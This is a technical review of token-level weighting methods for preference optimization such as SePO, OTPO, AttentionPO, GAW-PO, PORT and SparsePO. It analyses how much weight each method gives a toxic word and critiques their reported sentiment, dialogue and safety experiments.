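SePO assumes that a response's reward splits into token rewards and needs only one extra model, an *oracle* trained with DPO on part of the preference data. It scores each token by the log of the ratio between the oracle's probability and the reference model's. The loss includes only about 30% of the tokens, those with the highest scores in chosen responses and the lowest in rejected ones.

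SePO will probably keep an insult if the oracle has learned to avoid it, but will give no weight to an insult the oracle misses. In the six-word answer, SePO would keep about two words, so the insult would get half the weight. In the 200-word answer, the insult would share the weight with 59 other words and get 1.7%. The main weakness is the fixed percentage, because SePO keeps 30% of the tokens whether a response has one bad word or is hostile throughout.

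The oracle can be small, which reduces the computation needed. SePO's developers report that an oracle could supervise a policy with up to 16.8 times as many parameters, and that SePO beat competing methods on three public benchmarks.

TLCR (Token-Level Continuous Reward) uses GPT-4's judgements of individual tokens to train a *discriminator*, a classifier that separates good tokens from bad ones in context. The discriminator's confidence becomes the token's reward in reinforcement learning. TLCR can therefore penalise "idiot" more than "careless", whereas earlier token-level methods often gave every bad token −1, every neutral one 0 and every good one +1.

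TLCR assigns rewards directly, so a single insult can get a strongly negative reward however many polite words surround it. That suits the test case, provided GPT-4 marked similar insults as bad. But the reward reflects GPT-4's token labels, which may differ from the judgements of the people who labelled the pairs. The method is also expensive, because developers have to pay for the token labels, train the discriminator and run reinforcement learning, which DPO avoids. The reported gains over both whole-response and three-value rewards are on open-ended text generation.

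### Matching words across the pair

OTPO, from the 2025 ACL conference, derives its weights from the pair itself. It uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. The places are the tokens of the two responses, and the cost of moving mass from one token to another is the distance $d_{ij}$ between their hidden states. Leaving out a term that smooths the solution, the transport plan $\Gamma$ solves

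$$\min_{\Gamma\geq 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}+\text{a penalty for mass that stays put},\qquad w_i=\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}$$

A token's weight is the total mass it exchanges with the other response. The penalty is finite, so a token can keep its mass when every destination is far away. Tokens with a close counterpart therefore get higher weights than tokens without one.

This rule could easily miss an insult that appears in only one response. Suppose, for simplicity, that a token's weight is $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance to its nearest counterpart. If the five harmless words are each 0.2 from their nearest counterparts, each has a weight of 0.82. If "idiot" is 2 from its nearest counterpart, its weight is 0.14, and its share of the short answer's total weight falls from 17% under equal weighting to 3%.

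Two responses often differ in ways unrelated to the preference, such as an extra paragraph in one of them, and matching is meant to reduce the influence of these differences. Hidden states also reflect context, so "idiot" in "there you go, idiot" may lie close to "friend" in "there you go, friend". OTPO would then give weight to the comparison that matters, though this depends on the polite response having a word in the same role.

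Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO), another method from 2025, does the opposite. Dutulescu and colleagues describe it as giving lower weights to tokens that have a close match in the other response, because DPO would otherwise try to make the same content both more and less likely. An insult that occurs only in the rejected response would keep its weight. But AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them before the model takes context into account. If the chosen response says "nobody should call you an idiot", then "idiot" used as an insult in the rejected response counts as shared content and loses weight.

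OTPO adds little cost, because the policy already computes hidden states during training and only the matching is extra.

### Reading the model's attention

Language models use *attention* to combine information from different positions in a text. At each position, a layer assigns shares that add up to 1 across the text so far and mixes in information according to those shares. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn these shares into token weights in their method, AttentionPO. They show the reference model both responses without the preference label and ask it to reply "A" or "B" for the better one. They record how much of the last layer's attention falls on each response token as the model produces its answer, then repeat this with the responses swapped and average the results.

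After rescaling, the shares $a_t$ add up to 1 over each response, and the reward of a response with $T$ tokens becomes

$$\beta\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\rho_t$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token reward. Equal shares of $1/T$ give ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues make one correction, because models tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is. They reset its share to the average.

AttentionPO can concentrate weight far more than TIS-DPO. On average, the most heavily weighted token in a response received 9% to 12% of the total weight. Responses averaged between 235 and 366 tokens, so that token counted about thirty times as much as it would in DPO. If the insult in the 200-word answer were that token, it would get roughly 10% of the weight.

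It is unclear how often an insult would be given a high weight. The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", along with "doesn" and "wouldn" from "doesn't" and "wouldn't". The high weights on negations are encouraging, since a method that ignores negation misreads "not good". "Yes" and "True" probably determine which response is better in many of the question-answering pairs in the training data, but they may also stand out because they resemble verdicts. The instruction concerns overall quality, so a developer interested in toxicity could instead ask which response is ruder, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

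They acknowledge that they cannot compute an exact solution to their weighted objective, and they prove an upper bound on the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between their approximate policy and the best one. The bound grows with response length and with how unequal the weights are. When one token has thirty times the average weight in a response of 300 tokens, the bound is far above 1 unless the policy has barely changed, so it guarantees nothing for weights like those in the experiments.

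The experiments use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with basic training on example conversations (SFT) and one that its developers had already tuned more fully (Instruct). GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model's responses beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two instruction-following benchmarks. The AlpacaEval win rates below correct for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval, SFT | Arena-Hard, SFT | AlpacaEval, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
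|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 9.9% | 33.6% | 37.6% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| OTPO | 24.2% | 46.3% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| AttentionPO | 21.6% | 49.7% | 60.8% | 52.1% |

AttentionPO beats DPO clearly in two of the four comparisons and trails it slightly in the others. OTPO beats DPO in three, mostly by smaller margins. Huang and colleagues also had the Instruct model divide each response into parts and rate each part's importance from 1 to 5. Only about 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs produced usable ratings, but training on those for five epochs gave 61.4% on Arena-Hard, well above the result with attention, and 58.0% on AlpacaEval. Attention may therefore not be the best way to use a model's judgement of its own training data, though it needs only two extra forward passes per pair and no extra model.

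### Finding penalties that would do damage

GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, addresses gradient entanglement. It splits the inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients into contributions from each rejected token, then reduces the penalty on the tokens that contribute most.

For each rejected token, the method computes the gradient $g_t^-$ of its log-probability. It compares this with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, $g^+_{\text{pair}}$, and with the average over all chosen responses in the dataset, $g^+_{\text{global}}$:

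$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t^-,g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\;\langle g_t^-,g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A high score means that penalising the token would undo something the chosen responses support, so the token gets a low weight. Tokens the model already predicts confidently have tiny gradients. Dutulescu and colleagues scale these gradients up when they compute the chosen gradient, so that a few surprising words don't determine its direction. Chosen tokens always keep a weight of 1.

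The fraction in Dutulescu and colleagues' formula lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, a narrower range than the 0 to 1 they describe. In the most favourable case for the recipe example, the insult gets 0.73 and the five harmless words get 0.27 each, which gives the insult 35% of the weight. But if the insult's score is ten times as extreme as theirs, dividing by the largest score raises the harmless words' weights to about 0.48 each, and the insult's share falls to 24%. A more distinctive insult can therefore get a smaller share. In the 200-word answer, with the other words at a neutral 0.5, the insult gets 0.7% of the weight.

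Weighting rejected tokens less than chosen ones poses a further risk for toxicity control. Under DPO, raising the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. When rejected tokens have weights near 0.5 and chosen tokens have weights of 1, the same change increases the margin, so the policy can reduce the loss while toxic text becomes more likely. Weaker pressure against rejected text protects useful content in a flawed maths solution, but the benefit is less obvious when the rejected text is abusive.

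Dutulescu and colleagues tested GAW-PO on mathematics and similar tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 11 benchmarks. It averaged 41.99, against 41.02 for DPO, 41.34 for TIS-DPO and 40.52 for AAO. Most of the gain over DPO came from BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks was about 0.3 points.

Dutulescu and colleagues got a stronger result when they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002. DPO lost nearly all its performance, while GAW-PO's average rose to 47.82. They also report that random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones, so a weaker penalty on rejected text doesn't account for the whole improvement.

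Calculating a gradient for every token takes a lot of compute. Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the amount by measuring gradients only in a small set of added parameters, but calculating the weights for about 209,000 pairs still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. Developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data.

TI-DPO, the method that treats KL divergence as a limited budget, uses gradients for a different purpose. It takes the model's top candidate for the next word after the end of the text and measures how strongly that candidate's score depends on each token's input embedding. The final weight combines the size of this gradient with a preset bell curve over positions. An insult would get a high weight if it strongly affected what the model would write next. But the size of the gradient doesn't show whether a word makes the answer better or worse,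 and the bell curve adds weight to some positions regardless of their content. The method also requires a gradient computation for each response.

The TI-DPO paper reports higher accuracy than DPO, but two later comparisons did not reproduce the advantage. Dutulescu and colleagues measured an average of 40.91 for TI-DPO, just below DPO's average. On AlpacaEval, Huang and colleagues measured 35.4% for the Instruct model trained with TI-DPO, barely above its score before preference training. They applied the method to a new dataset and tuned only some of its settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

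### Ranking tokens to guard against wrong labels

The methods above assume that the preference labels are mostly right. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses token weights to limit the harm from wrong labels. For example, if someone accidentally marks the insulting recipe answer as the better one, DPO will make "idiot" more likely.

In their theory, a weight should shrink as the chance of a wrong label and the size of the token's gradient increase. Nobody knows the chance of a wrong label in real data, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the token probabilities in a training batch and gives each token a percentile $F$ between 0 and 1. It then compares the chosen and rejected tokens at the same position:

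$$w_t=\gamma\,\exp\!\big(-\rho\,(F_{r,t}-F_{c,t})\big)$$

where $F_{c,t}$ and $F_{r,t}$ are the percentiles of the chosen and rejected tokens, $\rho$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 1.5. The paper's overview diagram omits the minus sign, but the derivation requires it.

Suppose "idiot" has a percentile of 0.02 and the word at the same position in the polite answer has a percentile of 0.60. With the correct label, the weight is 1.79, compared with 1.5 for two equally ranked words. With the labels swapped, the weight is 1.26, so training still pushes the model towards the insult, but less strongly. PORT's weight depends on how unlikely the word is, so a rare but correct technical term in a chosen response would lose weight in the same way. Pairing words by position is also arbitrary once two responses diverge, since the 40th word of one answer may be unrelated to the 40th word of the other.

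The substitute only roughly matches the theory. Across 8,752 tokens, the difference in percentiles correlated at 0.45 with the gradient size multiplied by a simulated error rate, so it explains about a fifth of the variation. PORT needs no extra model or backward pass, but it needs several pairs per batch to rank tokens reliably.

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a set of general instructions and trained Llama-2-7B on them. PORT's win rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on. With Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS had nearly equal win rates of 53.6% and 53.8%. The comparison included no other token-level method. Because $\gamma$ multiplies every weight by 1.5, PORT trains with a larger effective $\beta$ than DPO at the same nominal setting. This could account for part of the difference.

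### How much weight reaches the insult

The table compares the insult's share of the weight in the 200-word answer, where equal weights would give it 0.5%. For TIS-DPO, GAW-PO and PORT, it assumes the highest possible weight for the insult and neutral weights for the other words. For SePO, it assumes that the oracle selects the insult, and for AttentionPO, that the insult gets the most attention.

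| Method | Source of the weight | Insult's share | Extra cost | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | 0.8% | Two more trained models, or two prompts | Safety, helpfulness, summaries |
| SePO | Oracle trained with DPO | 1.7% | One model, which can be small | Instruction following |
| TLCR | Discriminator trained on GPT-4's judgements | Separate negative reward | Token judgements, a classifier, reinforcement learning | Open-ended generation |
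| OTPO | Matching tokens across the pair | Below 0.5% without a close counterpart | One matching problem per pair | Instruction following |
| AttentionPO | Attention during a comparison | About 10% | Two forward passes per pair | Instruction following |
| GAW-PO | Conflict with chosen gradients | 0.7% | 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs | Maths, reasoning, code, questions |
| TI-DPO | Influence on the next word, plus position | No fixed value | One gradient computation per response | Instruction following, maths, code |
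| PORT | Probability ranks in a batch | 0.7% | Ranking tokens in each batch | Helpfulness and safety with wrong labels |

The main experiments on these eight methods include neither sentiment control nor toxicity scores like Perspective API's. The evaluations of TIS-DPO and PORT come closest, using a safety classifier to check the trained models' responses. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, PORT had a safety rate of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for DPO. Such classifiers mainly detect dangerous or harmful content, so they should flag a polite guide to breaking into a bank account but may well pass a refusal that contains a mild insult.

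## What did the sentiment experiments find?

The TDPO and SparsePO papers each include an experiment on sentiment control. SparsePO's is the better test of token weights because it compares methods with and without masks on the same data. In each experiment, the same sentiment classifier supplies both the training labels and the final scores.

### How the SparsePO experiment worked

Christopoulou and colleagues started with GPT-2-large fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. Each prompt was the first five to eight tokens of a review. The model wrote two continuations of each prompt, and the chosen response was the one that scored higher on the classifier Rafailov and colleagues had used for DPO.

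The score should be the estimated probability that a continuation is positive. Taken literally, the formula in the 2024 text subtracts that probability from 1 when a continuation is classed as negative, so a harsh review with a 5% chance of being positive would score 0.95. This is almost certainly a notation error, since training on such labels would reward harsh reviews as well as glowing ones.

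The comparison covers DPO, both versions of TDPO, MaPO, and SparsePO with either common or independent masks. It also includes two methods that treat the response as a whole, SimPO and DPOP. SimPO uses no reference model and compares the responses' average log-probability per token. DPOP adds a penalty to DPO when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model.

Christopoulou and colleagues trained each method with 17 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 20. Every 100 training steps, they used the policy to generate one continuation for each test prompt and recorded the average classifier score and average KL divergence from the reference model.

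### Reward against divergence

Each measurement is a point on a plot, with divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical one. A point is on a method's *Pareto frontier* if none of the method's other points has at least as much reward with less divergence. Suppose a method's three runs reach rewards of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90 at divergences of 5, 10 and 30. Only the first two are on the frontier, because the policy moved three times as far in the third run as in the second and reached the same reward.

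Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing scores at a single $\beta$ because a mask changes how strongly a given $\beta$ restrains the policy. That effect only moves a run along the frontier, whereas shifting the frontier requires more reward for the same divergence.

Christopoulou and colleagues present the results in a plot and a description, without a table of scores. The comparison of methods below is based on the description.

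| Method | Divergence | Classifier reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Tightly restricted | Below the other methods |
| SimPO and TDPO v1 | Larger than DPOP's | Above DPOP's |
| TDPO v2 | Slightly larger than v1's | No higher than v1's |
| MaPO | Moderate | Above DPO's, comparable to SimPO's and TDPO v1's |
| SparsePO, independent masks | Much wider range than any baseline | Reaches MaPO's |
| SparsePO, common mask | Much wider range than any baseline | Slightly below MaPO's |

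MaPO beat DPO at moderate divergence, but SimPO, which gives every token in a response the same weight, did about as well as MaPO. MaPO also computes its weights without using the preference labels, so its result can't show that preference training identified the words that matter.

TDPO v1 is the most useful comparison for the learned masks because SparsePO should reduce to it when every mask value is 1. If the experiments used TDPO's sign for the KL term, the two methods differ only in the masks, and the masks did not increase the reward. If they used the sign printed in the 2024 text, the comparison does not isolate the masks' effect, but it still gives no evidence that learned masks raise the reward.

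Small differences on the plot may not mean much. A frontier keeps only a method's best measurements, which favours lucky ones, and SimPO had more measurements to select from because Christopoulou and colleagues also tried two values of its margin setting. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the same classifier on the same task, averages each point over ten rounds of generation. The SparsePO experiment used one continuation per prompt, with no repeated training runs reported, so the common mask's slight loss of reward could be noise.

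### Is more divergence a gain?

Christopoulou and colleagues count SparsePO's wider range of divergence in its favour, since it came "at little to no cost in expected ground-truth reward". By the usual reading of the plot, however, a policy that diverges further for the same reward has done worse. The training objective penalises divergence, and *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* describes the top left corner of the plot, with perfect reward and minimal divergence, as the best place to be.

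Christopoulou and colleagues want divergence because it might make the responses more varied, but KL divergence doesn't measure variety. A policy that ends every review with "a wonderful film, I loved it" is far from the reference model, yet its endings don't vary. For summaries, they measured how much a model's outputs overlapped with one another. The 2024 text doesn't include a similar measurement for the film reviews, which would have tested their claim directly.

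High divergence also makes the reward less trustworthy, because classifiers are less reliable on unfamiliar text. A high score is most likely to be a classifier mistake at high divergence, where SparsePO's runs were more concentrated than any baseline's.

The masks can produce this pattern without freeing any particular words. When most reward-mask values are zero, the policy must change the probabilities of the few remaining tokens more to reach the same margin. Lowering $\beta$ in DPO has much the same effect. The KL terms may add to this effect because, whichever sign they have, the loss falls when the policy moves away from the reference model along one of the two responses.

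### How many tokens did the masks keep?

Christopoulou and colleagues tracked sparsity, the share of tokens with a mask value of zero, in the runs with independent masks. On chosen responses, the reward mask's sparsity always started at about 80%. It rose slightly and then fell steadily until the end of training, to as low as 20% in some runs. In a 50-token continuation, a drop from 80% to 20% would mean 10 tokens counted at first and 40 at the end.

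The fall grew as $\beta$ rose to 0.8 and shrank above that. The share of zeros in the divergence mask increased with $\beta$ and was below 20% when $\beta$ was sufficiently low.

At low $\beta$, the reward mask therefore removed most tokens while the divergence mask kept most of them, and the KL terms dominated the loss. This is odd for a method meant to emphasise informative words, because the KL term at a position does not depend on which word appears there. At high $\beta$, both masks were mostly zeros and the policy learned little. Intermediate values gave a better balance. Across their tasks, Christopoulou and colleagues found that $\beta$ values from 0.6 to 4 led to mid-range sparsity.

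They also suggest that runs with more zeros in the divergence mask had lower divergence because the zeros restrict how many tokens can diverge. This contradicts the method's objective, in which a low mask value weakens the penalty and lets a token diverge further. A simpler explanation is that a high $\beta$ lowers the divergence directly, as it does in DPO.

### Why the reward mask might widen

The paper hypothesises that the reward mask first identifies the tokens most informative about sentiment, then gradually includes more tokens at a rate that $\beta$ controls. It calls the task somewhat trivial because the reference model seems to recognise the important words before preference training begins. The paper's code-generation experiment partly fits this account. Almost any token in a program can stop it from running, and the reward masks in that experiment had far fewer zeros, with the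 share of zeros staying within a few percentage points of its starting value. But the experiment used a different model, StarCoder-1B, and that model's hidden states could produce fewer zeros in an untrained mask whatever the task.

The 80% figure is hard to attribute to learning. The reward mask gets no signal from the preference pairs at the first step, so its zeros at that point come from the mask network's random initialization and the ReLU. If sparsity was about the same at the start for every $\beta$, the runs probably all started from similar mask values. Only the slight rise in sparsity after that looks like learned selection.

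The later fall in sparsity could also happen without the mask finding informative words. The mask reinforces changes the policy has already made. As training continues, the policy changes the probabilities of more tokens, including incidental ones, and the mask can lower the loss by counting those too. Three passes over the same pairs leave plenty of time for this. If this explanation is right, falling sparsity could be an early sign of overfitting, and a mask with 20% zeros is again counting most tokens.

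A run whose mask started with few zeros would help distinguish the two explanations. If training selects informative words first, the mask should keep fewer tokens before it keeps more. The number of zeros isn't enough to decide between them, because it doesn't show which tokens were kept. The only evidence of that is a handful of colour-coded film reviews.

### TDPO's earlier result

Zeng and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment for TDPO, with the same starting model and classifier. Both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at low divergence, and v2 did better than v1. When they raised $\alpha$, the factor on v2's KL terms, to values from 1 to 5, the reward became harder to increase.

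Since TDPO gives every token reward full weight, its advantage over DPO came from the added KL terms. The result supports controlling divergence token by token, but not weighting some tokens more than others.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Zeng and colleagues ran DPO only at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Their DPO frontier comes from checkpoints at that setting, and another $\beta$ might have given a better one. Christopoulou and colleagues, who varied $\beta$ widely, did not reproduce the ranking of the two TDPO versions, since v2 moved slightly further from the reference model than v1 without getting a higher reward. They set $\alpha$ to 0.7, while Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5 for their later experiments. If a change in settings can reverse the order of two such similar methods, small gaps between SparsePO and its competitors are weak evidence that one method is better.

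### Dividing one reward among the words

Another early approach leaves the total reward alone and changes only which words receive it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the older two-stage method, in which a reward model scores a finished response. The policy gets no reward until the last token, so it has to work out through trial and error which words earned the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit, reads the attention in the reward model's last layer and divides the score accordingly:

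$$\hat r_t = b\,a_t\,r + (1-b)\,r\,\mathbf{1}[t=T],\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t = 1$$

Here $r$ is the score of the whole response, $a_t$ is the share of attention on token $t$, and $b$ sets how much of the score to spread across the tokens. $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. Suppose "a quiet delight" scores 0.9 and the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With $b$ at 1, the three words receive 0.09, 0.18 and 0.63. Ordinary training would give them 0, 0 and 0.9, which is similar because the word that carries the sentiment comes last. In "a delight from start to finish", ordinary training would put the whole score on "finish", even though "delight" carries the sentiment.

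The token rewards in Attention Based Credit always add up to $r$. Chan and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original one, so the method can only help the policy learn faster or avoid getting stuck. SparsePO offers no such guarantee, because a mask changes a response's total and can change which response scores highest. Attention Based Credit also gives every word the same sign as the whole response, so in a positive review that calls the opening weak, "weak" earns a small positive reward.

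Chan and colleagues report that their method made training faster and steadier in three settings, including dialogue, and sometimes produced a better final policy. *RED* (2024) compares their way of dividing the reward with a later one, but it tests them on question answering and summarization.

More recent work on token weights has mostly used other tasks too. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) tests its method, OTPO, on instruction following and summarization, with TDPO among the baselines. Dutulescu and colleagues illustrate GAW-PO's token weights with examples of a broken instruction, invented content and a factual error. The published abstract of SparsePO still lists sentiment control among its tests but gives no figure for it. The gains it reports are in win rate, 10 percentage points for summaries and 3 for dialogue.

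### One classifier for the labels and the scores

The same classifier labels the training pairs and scores the trained policy, so a high score shows only that the policy has learned to produce text the classifier rates highly. These scores are enough to compare training methods, but they don't show whether a method has learned what readers mean by a positive review.

The choice of classifier was partly a human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues switched to larger models for this task because they found that the default ones generated poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. Later experiments adopted the larger classifier as "ground truth", although it can also make mistakes.

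Many of the labels probably have little to do with tone. The continuation with the higher score wins however small the gap, so a pair scored 0.991 and 0.990 gets the same kind of label as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01. If half of all continuations were positive and the two in each pair were independent, half of the pairs would contain two positive reviews or two negative ones. Readers might see no difference in tone between two glowing reviews, and the label would depend on whatever made the classifier slightly more confident about one of them.

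This matters especially for token weights because, if the classifier relies heavily on words such as "wonderful" and "awful", those words determine the labels. A mask that concentrates on them will then do well whether or not they would determine a reader's judgement. The classifier processes words in context, so it need not work like a word list, but none of these experiments measures how much it relies on single words. A developer could measure this by swapping or negating the emotional words in a set of reviews and comparing the classifier's scores with readers' ratings.

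Scoring the trained policies with a second classifier, built from different data, would catch some of the same errors. But emotional words can mislead both classifiers, so people who don't know which method produced each review should also rate a sample of the reviews.

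## What did the dialogue and toxicity experiments find?

Christopoulou and colleagues tested SparsePO on dialogue using human preferences, whereas a classifier labelled the film reviews. Dialogue should be a natural test of the method, because they use the example of a toxic word in a response to explain why tokens should be weighted unequally. However, the 2024 dialogue results measure how much general ability the model kept, and the 2025 headline figure is an overall win rate. The direct measurements of toxicity come from other experiments, which used different training methods.

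### SparsePO on Anthropic's dialogues

Christopoulou and colleagues used Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, then used the result as the starting point and reference model for each preference method.

The experiments used Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public collection of six benchmarks, for testing. BigBenchHard and MuSR test reasoning, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro mostly test knowledge. IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It counts twice in the average, once for the share of individual instructions the model followed and once for the share of prompts where it followed every instruction.

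| Training | Mean of the other five benchmarks | IFEval, instructions | IFEval, prompts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.94 | 25.90 | 14.97 | 7.22 |
| DPO | 1.64 | 21.46 | 10.54 | 5.74 |
| TDPO v1 | 1.87 | 20.62 | 9.98 | 5.71 |
| TDPO v2 | 2.09 | 18.47 | 8.32 | 5.32 |
| SimPO | 1.80 | 19.90 | 9.24 | 5.45 |
| DPOP | 2.05 | 20.02 | 9.06 | 5.62 |
| MaPO | 1.96 | 22.78 | 12.57 | 6.45 |
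| SparsePO, common mask | 2.28 | 22.78 | 12.38 | 6.65 |
| SparsePO, independent masks | 1.95 | 22.78 | 11.28 | 6.25 |

Every preference method lowered the overall average, and the three masked versions lowered it least. DPO lowered it by 1.48 points, and SparsePO with a common mask lowered it by 0.57. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that their methods balance alignment and reasoning better than the others.

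However, these benchmarks don't measure alignment, such as whether a response is helpful, harmless or polite. The model with no preference training got the highest average, so a method could do well in this comparison by learning less from the preference pairs. Ruling that out would require a second measurement showing that the masked models had learned at least as much about what people prefer.

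The loss was also mostly in following instructions, with the two IFEval columns accounting for 86% of DPO's loss. On the other five benchmarks, five of the eight preference methods scored slightly above the starting model. These results don't clearly support Christopoulou and colleagues' suggestion that making a model more helpful and harmless may sacrifice some reasoning ability.

The model was so small that it had little reasoning ability to lose. Christopoulou and colleagues point out that MaPO beat every other method on MATH. MaPO's score of 0.91% corresponds to 12 correct answers out of 1,324, compared with 8 for DPO and 4 for the starting model.

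About half of the common mask's lead over DPO comes from the IFEval benchmark, and nearly all the rest comes from the MuSR benchmark, where the common mask scored 6.67 and DPO scored 3.77. Masking in general doesn't explain the MuSR gain, because the independent masks scored only 3.45 there.

The IFEval result is more consistent, since all three masked versions beat all five baselines in both columns, but the differences are still small. The model trained with the common mask followed every instruction in 67 of the 541 prompts, compared with 57 for DPO. The standard error of a count that size is about 7 prompts, so a gap of 10 between two single runs could easily be chance.

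MaPO's result makes it hard to conclude that the learned masks find toxic words. Its average falls between those of the two SparsePO versions, although it computes its weights without the preference labels and should give hardly any token a weight of exactly zero. The masked models therefore don't seem to need a sparse mask, or one that has learned which words people dislike, to keep their ability to follow instructions.

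### A gain of three points in dialogue

In the abstract of their November 2025 version, Christopoulou and colleagues report that SparsePO gained 3 win-rate points in dialogue. A *win rate* is how often a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The abstract doesn't name the judge or the method SparsePO beat, and it gives no margin of error.

The number of comparisons matters a lot for a gain this small. If two systems are about equally good, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is 4.4 points either way with 500 comparisons, 3.1 with 1,000, and 2.2 with 2,000. The margin could be up to 1.4 times as wide if the gain is the difference between two methods' separate win rates against a common opponent.

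Even a precise win rate wouldn't show whether the model had become less toxic, because the dataset combines preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose three quarters of the test dialogues concern helpfulness and the rest concern harmlessness. If the new method's win rate rises by 8 points on the first group and falls by 12 on the second, the overall gain is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12, or 3 points. A method that made the assistant worse at handling abuse could therefore have the same overall win rate as one that made it better. Reporting separate win rates for the two groups would show which had happened.

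The harmlessness group alone would still not isolate toxicity, because a judge may reject a polite answer that is dangerous, such as an explanation of how to pick a neighbour's lock. If the judge is automatic, such as another language model, length and tone also affect its verdicts, and their effect can differ from their effect on the people who labelled the training pairs.

The 2025 abstract also claims that SparsePO achieves its gains without compromising reasoning. The 2024 scores are compatible with this if reasoning means the five benchmarks other than IFEval, since the common mask's mean on those five rose from 1.94 to 2.28. The scores don't support a broader claim that the model kept all its abilities, because both versions of SparsePO followed fewer instructions than the starting model.

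### Why did a sparser mask work best for dialogue?

In the 2024 text, Christopoulou and colleagues compare the sparsity that worked best in different tasks.

| Task | Model | Source of the preference | Best sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Pythia 1.4B | People's choices between responses | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Summaries | GPT-J 6B | People's choices between summaries | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Python programs | StarCoder-1B | Whether the program passes its tests | 0.2 to 0.4 |

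They suggest that dialogue favours a sparser mask "possibly" because a toxic term immediately makes people reject a response. The quality of a summary and the correctness of a program depend on much of the text. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the main text of the 2024 version includes no toxicity measurement to test it.

The measured sparsity fits the hypothesis only loosely. At a sparsity of 0.6 to 0.8, the mask keeps between 40 and 80 words of a 200-word response. If a single one-word insult decided the preference, the ideal mask would keep only that word, for a sparsity of 0.995. If the 40 to 80 words were weighted equally, the insult would get between 1.3% and 2.5% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% in DPO. Most of the weight would still go to words that aren't toxic.

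Toxic terms also can't explain most rejections in human preference data. The mask must weight tokens in pairs without such terms too, so its best sparsity reflects everything people liked or disliked in the dialogues. The mask also covers the chosen responses, which should usually contain nothing toxic.

The three tasks use different models as well as different types of preference, and the models' masks may start with different numbers of zeros. The dialogue experiment also included an L1 penalty that favours small mask values. A fairer test would train the same model with the same penalty on the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs separately. If toxic terms cause the sparse mask, the harmlessness pairs should produce more zeros, especially in rejected responses that contain insults.

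It is also unclear how Christopoulou and colleagues judged the "best" sparsity for dialogue. For programs and summaries, they refer to alignment accuracy, meaning how well the outputs meet the target preference, but the main text's dialogue scores come from the general benchmarks. If those scores determined the best sparsity, the range of 0.6 to 0.8 would show which masks preserve the ability to follow instructions, which has little to do with detecting toxic words.

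The gains behind the best range for programs were modest. Christopoulou and colleagues had StarCoder write 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a collection of Python exercises, and paired programs that passed with programs that failed. Only 183 training problems had enough of both. They tested the trained models on MBPP's test problems and on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model trained with the common mask solved 64.8% of the MBPP problems, and the one trained with DPO solved 62.4%. On HumanEval, DPO did better, with 46.3% against 42.7%. DPO also did slightly better on both sets when the models had only one attempt.

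For summaries, the common mask produced text closer to the reference summaries than DPO or TDPO did at a similar level of variety. But it did worse on a measure that combines variety with faithfulness to the source, and the differences disappeared when Christopoulou and colleagues made the sampling more random. In the 2025 abstract, they claim no loss of faithfulness. Either the revised experiments no longer showed the earlier loss, or the new claim is based on a different measure. In both tasks, the results are too mixed to show that the best sparsity indicates how many words matter.

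### TIS-DPO and harmlessness

Liu and colleagues report that TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by comparing two models with opposite tendencies, significantly outperformed several baselines on harmlessness and helpfulness. Their evaluation includes a safety classifier, so it measures what training on such data is meant to improve more directly than general benchmarks do. PORT also had a higher safety rate than DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which is similar evidence that weighting tokens can improve safety.

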